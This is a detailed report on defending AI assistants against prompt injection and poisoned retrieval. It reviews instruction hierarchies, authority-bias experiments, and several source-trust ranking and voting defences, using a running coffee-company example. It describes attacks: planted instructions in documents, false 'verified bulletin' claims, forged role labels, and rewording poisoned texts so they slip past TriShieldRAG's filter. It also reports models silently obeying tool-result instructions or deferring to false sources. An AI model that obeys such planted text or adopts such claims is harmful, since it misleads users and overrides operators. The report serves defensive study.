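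The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules are fixed, while context alone can override a guideline. Tool outputs and any quoted or untrusted text inside other messages rank below all five levels, in a category called "No Authority". The model should ignore instructions in such text unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to that text. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to a December 2025 version, so the wording may have changed.

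A rule that gives documents no authority is stricter than one that gives them the lowest rank. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) summarises the ranking as system, developer, user, tool, and allows a model to follow a lower-priority instruction that conflicts with nothing above it. Read literally, that allows the assistant in the earlier example to follow the instruction on the descaling page and add a fact about penguins, because neither the company nor the customer has forbidden it. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should leave the fact out, because instructions in a document have no authority.

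Delegation is necessary because users ask assistants to follow documents, such as a set-up guide. If somebody has tampered with the guide, the model has to infer how much the user meant to delegate. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models don't yet fully match the spec.

The 2026 publication describes how OpenAI trains for the ranking. In each exercise, a high-ranking message contains a simple instruction, such as to answer only yes or no, and a lower-ranking message is designed to make the model break it. A short program checks the reply, so the training doesn't depend on another model's judgement. After this training, GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86. Its win rate in chat comparisons with o1, an older model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, although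 OpenAI lists that result under "No capability regressions". As described, the exercises train a model to follow the higher-ranking instruction, but don't teach it which factual claims to believe.

### Position, role and label

A system message differs from a retrieved document in role, position and usually wording, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors. They had AI agents running Claude Opus 5 write 1,080 scenarios with up to five incompatible instructions each, reviewed the scenarios, and sent them to 14 open-weight models. In one scenario, instructions from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different style for naming data fields. Qwen3-8B used the style from the tool result.

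Position strongly affected which instruction the models followed. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions in the same message, 72% to 95% followed the first. When the same two instructions were in separate messages, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points.

The system role provided less protection than the hierarchy is meant to. When an operator's instruction placed first in the system message conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later one most of the time. But models in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, followed the operator's instruction in most of the conflicts where they took an action. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, models followed the operator's policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. The gap was 6 to 49 points,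 and it appeared in all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B followed the user over a conflicting tool result in 53% of cases, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 76%. Judging by a keyword search, at most 2.9% of replies in the two-way tests mentioned the conflict or hedged, so users would seldom have noticed it.

These figures don't measure injection success, because the instructions were harmless and the tool result came from reading a configuration file, which might reasonably contain instructions. Laddha and colleagues also did not test any closed commercial models. Their results are a good reason to test the intended model with the intended message layout, because a message's role alone may not give it the operator's authority.

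### More trust levels than roles

An operator with six kinds of source may want more distinctions than a few message roles allow. Zhang and colleagues tested one way to add them, which was to give each instruction a number and tell the model to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflict. Their benchmark has 853 coding and instruction-following tasks, with up to 12 priority levels.

The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%. According to the same paper, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the report published with the model) reports scores over 99% on two-level tests, such as attempts to extract the system prompt.

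A model passed a task only if it satisfied every winning instruction. The coding tasks have six winning instructions on average, so a model that got each one right 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 43% of the tasks (0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43). A low pass rate therefore doesn't mean that a model usually ranks two instructions wrongly.

Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points between versions of the tasks with six levels and no conflicts and versions with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. But in a variant where larger numbers took priority, the researchers shifted the numbers by up to three without changing their order. For five of six models, this flipped the result between pass and fail on at least 8% of coding tasks. An operator who labels the wiki 80 and the partner feed 60 therefore can't assume that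 the model will use only the order of those numbers.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes conflicts between instructions at many priority levels as an unsolved problem. It distinguishes between failing to notice the relevant instructions, failing to work out which one takes priority, and failing to act on the right decision. Laddha and colleagues' data rule out the possibility that any model they tested kept even two declared priority levels in order in at least 95% of usable replies.

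### A wrong answer from a "verified source"

Even a model that ranks instructions perfectly must still decide which statements are true. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested how a claim's stated source affects that decision. They asked eight models trivia questions with no note, with a note attributing the correct answer to a verified source, and with a note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source. A "flip" occurred when a model answered correctly without a note but adopted the wrong answer when the note gave it.

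The note flipped between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models. For comparison, a user who claimed to be a domain expert asserted the same wrong answers. The last two columns below show how much each note raised the rate of wrong answers on a matched set of 1,024 questions.

| Model | Correct answers flipped by a "verified source" | Rise in wrong answers, verified source | Rise in wrong answers, user claiming expertise |
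|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 points | 20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 points | 15.2 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

The first four models deferred far more to the source than to the user. The difference was smaller in the other three. In Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, the user's claim had at least 75% of the source's effect, and in OLMo-2 the two effects were similar. Gemini resisted both the source and the user, so deference isn't inevitable, though the researchers could interpret only 77% of its replies.

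The wording may have exaggerated the contrast, because the user was only "pretty sure" while the note from the source was worded without any doubt. In a later test on three models, the prompt named the speaker and then quoted the same claim from each speaker, and a gap of 20 to 50 points remained.

In these tests, the models responded to an unverified statement about a text's source, which any author could put in a document. The models could also already answer the questions correctly, which gave them a basis for rejecting false text. A support assistant has no prior information about this week's prices or a new machine's descaling interval, so it may be easier to mislead.

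### Removing the source direction

Kumar and Chopra also looked for the effect inside the open-weight models. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts in which a verified source endorsed a wrong answer, then subtracted the average for the same questions without attribution:

v = mean(wrong answer from a verified source) − mean(no attribution)

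The result, v, is the source direction, meaning the average shift in the activations that the note causes. They computed a user direction in the same way from the user's claims. To remove a direction, they scaled it to length 1, written v̂, and subtracted the part of the activations h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

The prompt still contains the note, but the model continues its computation without that part of the signal. The table shows how much each removal changed the rate at which models gave the endorsed wrong answer.

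| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| | User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 points | +8.4 points |
| | User | −9.4 points | −16.1 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 points | −37.2 points |
| | User | 0.0 points | −33.8 points |

Removing the source direction lowered compliance with the false source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction hardly affected it. Training a model to stop agreeing with users may therefore leave its deference to sources almost unchanged.

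The separation is clearest in GPT-OSS. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did, so the two directions aren't independent there. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, removing an unrelated control direction worked as well as removing the source direction, and Kumar and Chopra left that model out of their causal claim.

Removing the source direction also lowered compliance with false claims in a block formatted as a retrieved document, by about 20 to 31 points. But an operator who rents a closed model can't edit its activations. The researchers don't offer the method as a defence against prompt injection, and they didn't test whether an edited model still learns from correct sources, which retrieval depends on.

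### How well models judge a source's authority

A model could be more selective if it could identify which sources deserve deference. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this ability in five open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models ranked websites by authority, which the study measured by PageRank, a score based on links from other important pages. They also ranked basketball players, films and songs, for which the measure was the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on each. A rank correlation of 1 means that a model's order matches the reference exactly, and 0 means no relation.

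| What the models ranked | Best rank correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 0.75 | Qwen3-32B |
| Basketball players | 0.89 | Llama-3-8B |
| Films | 0.90 | Qwen3-32B |
| Songs | 0.53 | Qwen3-32B |

Given only the domain names of two websites far apart in PageRank, the best model picked the more prominent one 99.8% of the time. For sites close in rank, the best result from names alone was 52%.

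Adding text from the pages often made the judgement worse. When Qwen3-32B scored a whole list of sites, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63 with the text, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 0.66 to 0.27. Yao and colleagues suggest that long, varied text draws attention to surface features. Text did help with pairs of sites close in rank, where accuracy reached 84%, so the abstract's statement that it "consistently degrades" judgement is too strong. Operators worried about poisoning have another reason to leave the text out, because it is the part an attacker writes.

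The third task tested whether these judgements improve answers, using 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine, with ten web documents each. Qwen3-14B answered 58.3% correctly using all ten documents, and 76.7% when it first scored the source addresses and kept only the document it rated most authoritative. Keeping the most relevant document instead gave 51.7%, about as good as guessing. The other four models reached between 64% and 72% with their best authority setting. These gains are useful, but the test suited the method because the researchers had deliberately mixed high- and low-PageRank sources.

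PageRank measures prominence, so, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, it can undervalue an expert academic blog or an official site with few incoming links. A score for a whole domain also can't distinguish a Reddit user's honest account from a paid promotion in the same thread, which is the distinction that matters for defending against WARP.

### Labels that the system sets

A label is only as reliable as the party that writes it. Suppose a customer posts a review that opens by calling itself a verified bulletin from the manufacturer, then gives a descaling interval of twelve months. The coffee company's software stores this record:

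| Part of the record | Who sets it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The company's software, based on the form that received the text | Customer review |
| Account | The login system | The customer's account number |
| Text | The customer | A claim to be a verified bulletin, followed by the false interval |

The customer controls only the last row. Ordinary code can rely on the source field because it reads the field separately from the text. A language model receives both in one stream, where the company's label, "customer review", is a few words away from the customer's claim, "verified bulletin", and nothing forces the model to give the company's label more weight.

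Research that Laddha and colleagues cite suggests that models can follow the wrong label. One study found that phrases such as "CEO requires" inside a user's message influenced models more than the system role did. In another, attackers raised their success rate by formatting text in a tool's output to look like separate chat messages. Forged roles had a similar effect in the chatbot plugins described earlier. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker can also tag a malicious instruction with a high numbered privilege level, but they tested only numbers set by a trusted party.

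The company can delete anything in a review that imitates the format of its own labels, and it can tell the model that only labels outside the review count. But it can't delete every phrase like "according to the manufacturer", because honest reviews also contain such phrases.

An accurate source label can still do harm. The distributor's monthly descaling advice reached the company wiki through a colleague's summary, so the software would correctly record its source as the wiki. If the operator then presents all wiki pages to the model as verified, Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that the model will be more likely to adopt the advice. In every open-weight model they tested, notes worded as hedged suggestions flipped the fewest answers and notes with a verified attribution flipped the most. It seems sensible to describe the route plainly, as in "customer review, not checked", and to keep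 "verified" for text that somebody has checked. The evidence is indirect because Kumar and Chopra tested short notes on trivia questions, not labels in a working RAG system.

### What prompt-injection scores measure

A developer's prompt-injection score applies only to the channel tested. GPT-5's 99% score came from two-level conflicts, such as users trying to extract the system prompt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports better resistance to direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instruction into the chat. Neither result measures resistance to instructions in a web page, a tool response or an uploaded file. The article recommends testing retrieval systems, uploads, browsing tools and connectors to other software as well as the underlying model.

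OpenAI says that its hierarchy training improved how GPT-5 Mini handles instructions in tool outputs, as measured by a public benchmark and an internal set of attacks. The internal attacks are similar to one that OpenAI had demonstrated against an older version of its Atlas browser. OpenAI calls this internal test static, meaning the attacks don't change in response to the model. A real attacker can revise a failed attempt, as Pulipaka and colleagues did when they adapted their memory attack to a defence.

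None of these tests measures false-claim poisoning, because they count a failure only when the model obeys an unauthorised instruction. An assistant that repeats the false twelve-month interval it reads would pass, because it has not followed any such instruction.

Kumar and Chopra propose a test that would fill this gap. It would keep a tool's claim fixed while changing the claim's stated source, then vary whether the claim is true. Models would be scored on both rejecting false claims and using correct ones. The second score is necessary because a model could get a perfect score on the first by ignoring every document.

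## Ranking and filtering documents by source trust

A model may ignore a source label. The retrieval software can instead use the source field to filter or rank documents before passing them to the model. It can drop documents from less trusted sources, or rank them lower so that they need a closer match to the question to be included.

### Multiplying similarity by a source score

The simplest version multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a score for its source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this formula:

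score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here λ(s) is the prior for source type s, a fixed number for how much the operator trusts that type. The priors are 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

Multiplying similarity by a source's prior λ can effectively exclude low-trust sources. Suppose the coffee company gives the manufacturer's manual a prior of 0.95 and customer reviews 0.40. If the manual's similarity to a question is 0.6, it scores 0.57. A review would need a similarity above 1.4 to beat it, but cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Adding the prior instead penalizes reviews less. With 0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × λ, the manual scores 0.67 and a review overtakes it at a similarity of about 0.74, which an attacker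 can probably reach by copying the question into the review.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested multiplication on 120 health documents, including ten they wrote to make false medical claims about the topics of their ten test questions. For each question, the system fetched the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. The share of relevant documents among the five rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

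The effect on the hostile documents was much smaller. Their share of the top five fell from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places. The share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Judging by the figures for each question, at least one hostile document reached the top five for every question, with or without the priors.

This should have been an easy test, because all ten hostile documents carried the low-credibility types "AI-generated" or "user-generated". The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who obtained a high-reliability label would avoid the penalty entirely. For the two questions where results got worse, they suggest that the priors pushed out harmless documents from other low-rated sources and hostile ones took their places. Reranking also only reorders the 15 candidates that the system selects by similarity alone, so it can't promote a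 trusted document outside that set or help if an attacker fills all 15 places with poisoned text.

The experiment used ten questions and hand-chosen priors, with no significance test, so its evidence is only preliminary. It suggests that a source score can improve the average result while barely reducing exposure.

### TriShieldRAG's trust score

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines a source score with two other signals in a system of three stages, or rings. The first screens each document for suspicious text, ideally before it enters the index. The second calculates a trust score for each retrieved document and drops those with the lowest scores. The third gives the question and the remaining documents to three models from different companies and looks for an answer that at least two of them share.

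The second ring uses this formula and drops any document that scores below 0.35:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is 1.0 for a source on the operator's trusted list, 0.5 for an unknown source and 0.1 for one marked as hostile. Consistency measures how much of a document's wording appears in the other retrieved documents. Relevance is the retriever's score, and it gets the smallest weight because attackers write their text to maximise it.

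The first two rows below are the cases that matter most for an attacker. The others show how the cut-off treats some further combinations.

| Document | Provenance | Consistency | Relevance | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, from a source marked fully trusted | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | Kept |
| Poisoned, unknown source, perfect match to the question | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.425 | Kept |
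| Poisoned, source marked hostile, perfect match | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.245 | Dropped |
| The same, but sharing 60% of its wording with other results | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.455 | Kept |
| Honest, unknown source, original wording, looser match | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.345 | Dropped |

Mohanty and colleagues present the 0.45 minimum as a guarantee that this ring never drops a clean document with a correct trusted label. The same minimum also stops the ring from dropping a false page on a trusted wiki, even if nobody recorded that the page came from outside. The fourth row shows that even a correct "hostile" label doesn't ensure removal.

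Among unknown sources, the cut-off in the last row can favour attackers over honest authors, because an attacker tailors the text to a particular question, while an honest author writes a useful page without one in mind.

### Three rings and one blind spot

Mohanty and colleagues attacked the system with PoisonedRAG's published texts, five for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions. The attack succeeded on 79% of questions without a defence and on 1% with all three rings of the defence. Nearly all of that improvement came from one rule in the first ring, which gives any document containing the exact question a suspicion score of 0.5, just enough to be blocked. PoisonedRAG's simple attack triggers this rule because it puts the question at the start of every text.

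When the researchers left the question out of the texts and gave them ordinary titles, all 500 passed the first ring. On Natural Questions, the attack then succeeded on 62% of questions with TriShieldRAG and 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA the rates were 85% and 86%. These results show more clearly that TriShieldRAG gave no protection than that it made the attack more successful on Natural Questions, especially since the undefended system used one model instead of three. Leaving out the question lowered the attack's success against the undefended system from 79% to 56%, although the paper says the attacker loses nothing by it.

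In all of these tests, the poisoned documents were tagged "hostile", which gave them a provenance score of 0.1. Ordinary passages, whose source was on no list, got 0.5, an advantage of 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.18 in the ranking. Mohanty and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, because an operator who could already tag an attacker's documents would have solved the problem. The 62% success rate comes from a system that had a correct label for every poisoned document.

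The second and third rings both evaluate the retrieved documents as a group, which is the blind spot the paper's title refers to. Texts written to support one false claim share much of their wording, so they raise one another's consistency scores. Poisoned documents gained the advantage when they made up 21% of the retrieved documents on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. The researchers had expected this to happen at 50%.

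The third ring doesn't correct this, because its three models read the same passages. To measure the effect, the researchers set the number of poisoned texts among the five that reached the later rings.

| Poisoned texts among five | Answers that matched the attacker's | Mean agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
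| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when nearly all their answers were wrong. Their agreement shows that the passages are consistent with one another, as five copies of the same false claim would be. On several questions, Claude, the strongest of the three, answered correctly or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

When the models disagree, the third ring drops the least trusted third of the documents and tries again. The paper partly attributes the extra failures under attack to this retry, which it says removes clean documents. Its controlled test offers little support for that explanation. With no poisoned texts, the retry removed a clean document on 11 of 100 questions, because the models had phrased the same fact differently. It did so on six questions with one poisoned text, on one question with two, and never with three or more.

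### ReliabilityRAG: the largest group of documents that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, avoid part of this problem by having the model read each document separately first. The method has four steps:

1. A language model answers the question from each document alone. The system sets aside any document that yields "I don't know".
2. A second model compares every pair of answers. It specialises in natural language inference, which means judging whether one statement supports or contradicts another.
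3. The system draws a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two documents whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest group of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set, and gives only those documents to the model for the final answer.

In this version, a document's rank matters only when two groups tie for largest, in which case the system keeps the group with the higher-ranked documents. Suppose the manual ranks first and gives three months, as does the fourth result, while the second and third give twelve. The groups are the same size, so the system keeps the one containing the manual. But if a fifth result also gives twelve months, that group becomes the largest and the system discards the manual.

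For longer lists, a second version gives rank more influence. It draws 20 samples of two documents each, choosing higher-ranked documents more often, and looks for the largest group of samples whose answers agree. In the tests, each document had 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. With 50 documents, the first has about 10% of the total weight and the last has less than 0.1%.

Shen and colleagues also prove a guarantee. With a perfect contradiction test, the largest group is exactly the set of honest documents whenever the attacker controls fewer than half. With an imperfect test, the attacker may control at most a fifth, and the test's error rates must stay within two limits:

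ε₁ < μ / m

ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

In this formula, m is the number of honest documents and e is about 2.718. The error ε₁ is finding a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ is missing a contradiction between an honest answer and a hostile one. Both μ and δ are small positive constants, with μ below one half and δ below one. Under these conditions, the chance that the chosen group contains a hostile document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

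The first limit is strict. With 20 documents, four of them hostile, and μ set to a quarter, the test must wrongly flag fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs as contradictory, though it can miss up to about 25% of real contradictions. The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, but one oddly worded honest answer could seem to contradict several others. The method may tolerate more error in practice. In simulations where the test wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions, hostile documents rarely got through unless there were more than about three among 10 documents or seven among 20.

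A bigger difficulty is that the theorem counts only documents relevant to the question. In the Google results that Shen and colleagues used, between 19% and 31% of documents contained the correct answer, depending on the benchmark. Ten results would include two or three such documents, so adding one hostile document would make it more than a fifth of the relevant set.

Despite this, the measured results are good. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 100 questions about news events from RealtimeQA. The model received ten retrieved documents, and the researchers replaced either the first or the last with a poisoned one.

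| Questions | System | No attack | Planted instruction, first / last | False claim, first / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | No defence | 77% | 49% / 64% | 45% / 55% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% / 76% | 70% / 76% |
| Natural Questions | No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% / 41% | 58.6% / 63.6% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66% | 59.6% / 65.4% | 64.2% / 65.8% |

The protection is weaker when the poisoned document ranks first. With 50 documents and the small model Mistral-7B, the sampling version's final selection included a planted instruction for 61.4% of RealtimeQA questions when the poisoned document ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked last. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker will struggle to reach the top because search engines have fought manipulation for decades. WARP weakens that argument because its attacker adds a comment to a page that already ranks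 well.

The researchers in these experiments took snippets from Google and reordered them with a model that scores relevance to the question, so the ranking didn't measure source quality alone. Because an attacker can write text that scores well on relevance, first place may be easier to reach than the argument about search engines implies.

The method can also miss a planted instruction that doesn't change the answer. If a page gives the correct descaling interval but also asks for a remark about penguins, it doesn't contradict the other documents, so the method may put it in the largest group. The first step also shows every document to a model, so an operator should make sure that this model has no tools to misuse.

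### RA-RAG: estimating reliability from agreement

Search engines supply a ranking, but an operator with a dozen suppliers and forums may have no scores for them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the scores from how often the sources agree. Their system, RA-RAG, keeps each source's documents separate and gets one answer from each source. The final answer is the one with the most weight behind it:

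ŷ = argmaxᵤ Σᵢ vᵢ · 1(ŷᵢ = u)

Here ŷᵢ is source i's answer, vᵢ is its weight, and 1(ŷᵢ = u) equals 1 if source i gave answer u and 0 otherwise. A separate program removes answers that the source's documents don't support, and another groups answers that mean the same thing.

To set the weights, the system puts a list of check questions to every source. It starts by giving all N sources equal weight and finds the winning answer to each question. It then scores each source and converts the score to a weight:

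wᵢ = (answers from source i that match the winner) / (questions that source i answered)

vᵢ = N × wᵢ − 1

The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. With four sources, one that matches the winning answer 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.6, and one that matches half the time gets 1, so one source of the first kind can outvote two of the second. A source that matches less than a quarter of the time gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer. To save time, the system can consult the sources in order of reliability and stop once it has enough relevant answers.

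Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on three public benchmarks with simulated sources, using 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. In one setting, source reliability varied around an average of 60%. In another, each source was right either 90% or 10% of the time. They report that RA-RAG consistently beat the other methods, including an equal-weight vote, when sources differed in reliability.

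The simulation draws each source's reliability separately, which suits a method that learns from agreement. Shen and colleagues object that nobody has shown RA-RAG to withstand a deliberate attack. A patient attacker could run a source that is accurate on everything except one subject. If the source gives a false answer to only one of 120 check questions, its score falls by less than a percentage point, and it keeps nearly all its weight when a user asks about that subject.

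### When agreement misleads

Agreement between sources is evidence when they reached the same answer separately. Suppose the coffee company checks five sources with ten questions. Three sources copied their text from the distributor that sells descaling fluid, and they give the same wrong answers to four questions. The other two are independent and answer all ten correctly. If all five sources have equal weight, the wrong answer wins three to two on each of those four questions.

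RA-RAG's procedure then widens the copies' lead. The copies match the winning answer on all ten questions and get a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4 each. The correct sources match it on six and get 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2 each. In the next round the copies win by 12 to 4. If the system counted the three copies as one source, the correct sources would win the first round by two to one, and their combined weight would settle at 4 against the distributor's 0.8.

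A system can count copies as one source only if it can recognize them as copies. An exact-match filter removes identical texts, but it removes none of PoisonedRAG's passages, which have the same meaning in different words. The same problem arises without an attacker when three websites summarize one leaflet. Limiting each source to one document in the results, a form of the source-diversity quota that Mohanty and colleagues suggest, would stop one forum from filling the list, but an attacker with several domain names could still be counted as several sources.

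Coordinated pages can also make a system give a wrong answer confidently when the search results don't contain the correct one. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) describes 48 fictional cases in which the first search returned a provisional notice and a set of coordinated pages, all supporting the same false answer. RobustRAG, which reads each passage separately and combines keywords from the answers, was wrong in all 48. TrustRAG, which looks for suspicious clusters of passages, was wrong in 24 and declined to answer the other 24.

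Neither defence could do that, because the official record with the true answer wasn't among the documents it received. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the result reflects the defences' usual performance. A system that used two more searches to look for the fact that would settle the dispute answered 45 cases correctly, while the same model answered 38 with ordinary follow-up searches. No rule for weighing the original documents could have produced this gain, but it may not carry over to the web because the cases were templated and the search engine was simple.

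Many questions about a company can be answered from only one document, such as the leave policy. If someone alters that document, ReliabilityRAG has no other answer to compare it with, and RA-RAG's vote includes only that document. TriShieldRAG might give the document a low consistency score, but would still keep it if it were labeled as trusted. Checking whether sources agree therefore helps least with the internal documents whose claims the assistant is most likely to repeat without question.

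### Correct sources with low scores

The main objection to all these methods is that they can suppress a correct source. A technician's blog may be the first to report that a new machine clogs after one month. The blog has a low prior, shares little wording with the official pages and contradicts the manual. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's formula ranks it lower, TriShieldRAG may drop it, and ReliabilityRAG excludes it if two older pages repeat the manual's advice.

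RA-RAG scores sources by how often they match the winning answer, so it also penalises a source for being right when most others are wrong. Hwang and colleagues criticise fixed scores based on reputation because a little-known source may be more accurate than a famous one.

A low trust score can also persist, because the system gets no feedback on sources it never shows. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested a version that adjusted the priors after each of ten questions, using the correct relevance labels as feedback. The prior for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995. The priors for blogs, user-generated content and unknown sources didn't change, because none of their documents reached the top five.

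New documents from established sources need separate treatment. Suppose the manufacturer finds a fault and shortens the descaling interval to one month, while four older pages still say three. A fixed source score favors the correction, because the manufacturer ranks above the other sites. A count of documents favors the old interval by four to one. RA-RAG's weights may also favor the old interval. With five sources, a manufacturer that scores 0.95 has a weight of 3.75, while four websites that score 0.6 each have a combined weight of 8.

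Letting recent documents override older ones works better if the operator also checks their source. Attackers already exploit rules based on date alone by claiming that the facts have changed, and GPT-5.5 accepted such claims most of the time in the single-document experiments. The company could let a new care notice replace an old one only if it came from the manufacturer, which would accept the correction and exclude a stranger's claim about it.

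Measured losses in the absence of an attack are small. With ten documents, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy across three models and two question sets ranged from one point below the undefended system's to six points above it. The sampling version, with 50 documents, was more accurate than the undefended system in all six comparisons. These gains are plausible because many search results were irrelevant or wrong even without poisoning. Blocking user-generated sites also reduced one research agent's measured quality only slightly.

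These averages don't resolve the objection. Most benchmark questions have one settled answer that many pages report, such as where the Titanic sank, so the majority is usually right. A method could get every question wrong where only a single blog was correct and still show no overall loss if such questions were rare. None of the four ranking and voting papers reports separate results for questions where the low-scored source is right. A fair test would collect such questions, for example about product faults that users noticed before the manufacturer did, and measure how often each method keeps the correct document.

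Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority, and that some questions have several valid answers. They suggest that a future version could look for more than one large group of agreeing documents, then summarise each view or ask the user what they meant. That wouldn't help a lone blog, because one document isn't a large group. The coffee company could instead keep low-scored documents out of the answer but send any that contradict the manual to an employee, who can ask the manufacturer whether the new machine clogs after a month.

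## Rules for admission, separation and permissions

Besides ranking and filtering the documents the model reads, an operator can limit what enters the corpus and what the assistant may do after reading it. These limits don't require anyone to recognise a poisoned document, and they apply whatever question a user asks. Few other defences apply this broadly, and only 2 of the 56 defence papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues deal with attacks on questions or records that the attacker can't name in advance.

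### Biba's model

In 1977 Kenneth Biba set out a formal model for protecting the integrity of data. Every document and every running program (a process) has an integrity level, and data of low integrity must not flow into data or actions of high integrity. With L(p) for the level of a process and L(d) for the level of a document, the two main rules are:

process p may read document d only if L(d) ≥ L(p)

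process p may write to document d only if L(p) ≥ L(d)

The read rule protects a process from data of lower integrity than its own, and the write rule stops it from passing bad data to higher integrity levels. Biba also barred a process from invoking a higher-integrity process, which would bypass the write rule.

Suppose the coffee company uses three trust levels: 3 for text approved by a named reviewer, 2 for unreviewed text from staff or contracted firms, and 1 for everything else. Its staff assistant runs at level 3 because it can issue refunds. The strict read rule would prevent it from ever opening customers' tickets, which are level 1, even though opening them is much of its job.

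A variant called the low-water mark lets a process read anything but lowers its level to match:

L(p) after reading d = min(L(p), L(d))

An employee asks whether a customer qualifies for a refund. After reading the refund policy, which is at level 3, the assistant can still issue a refund. It then reads the ticket and drops to level 1. It can tell the employee what the policy allows and what the customer wrote, but it can no longer issue the refund, edit the policy page or email anyone, so the employee issues the refund herself. An instruction planted in the ticket can't make the assistant take any of those actions. This is close to the privilege rule in the NCSC blog post quoted earlier.

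The assistant also ends up at level 1 if it reads the ticket before the policy, because the minimum never rises. A new session can start at level 3 if it carries nothing over from the old one.

The weakness of this variant is that everything tends to end up at the lowest trust level. An assistant that opened one ticket would be useless for payments until someone restarted it. Security engineers had met the opposite problem in 1969 with a secrecy rule that raised a document to the highest level in use, so a dictionary that someone consulted while writing a secret report became secret too.

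### Admission

An operator can't assign a level without knowing where a text came from, so the indexing software should record the author, the sender, the route (which form, mailbox or feed) and the time of arrival. It must keep author and sender in separate fields and accept "unknown" as an author. Otherwise, a buyer who saves a distributor's PDF will appear to have written it.

In the practitioner's guide *RAG security*, Schneider (2026) similarly recommends checking a document's origin before embedding it and keeping an audit trail of what entered, when and from where. Schneider, who sells security assessments, says teams often spend hours checking users' questions and then accept documents unchecked as internal data.

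Outside text can stay in quarantine, a store that the assistant can't search, until a reviewer approves it. Software can first scan it for hidden text and for phrases typical of planted instructions, so that the reviewer can concentrate on checking the claims. The distributor's PDF, for example, recommends monthly descaling, and the distributor sells descaling fluid, so the reviewer would check that advice with the manufacturer.

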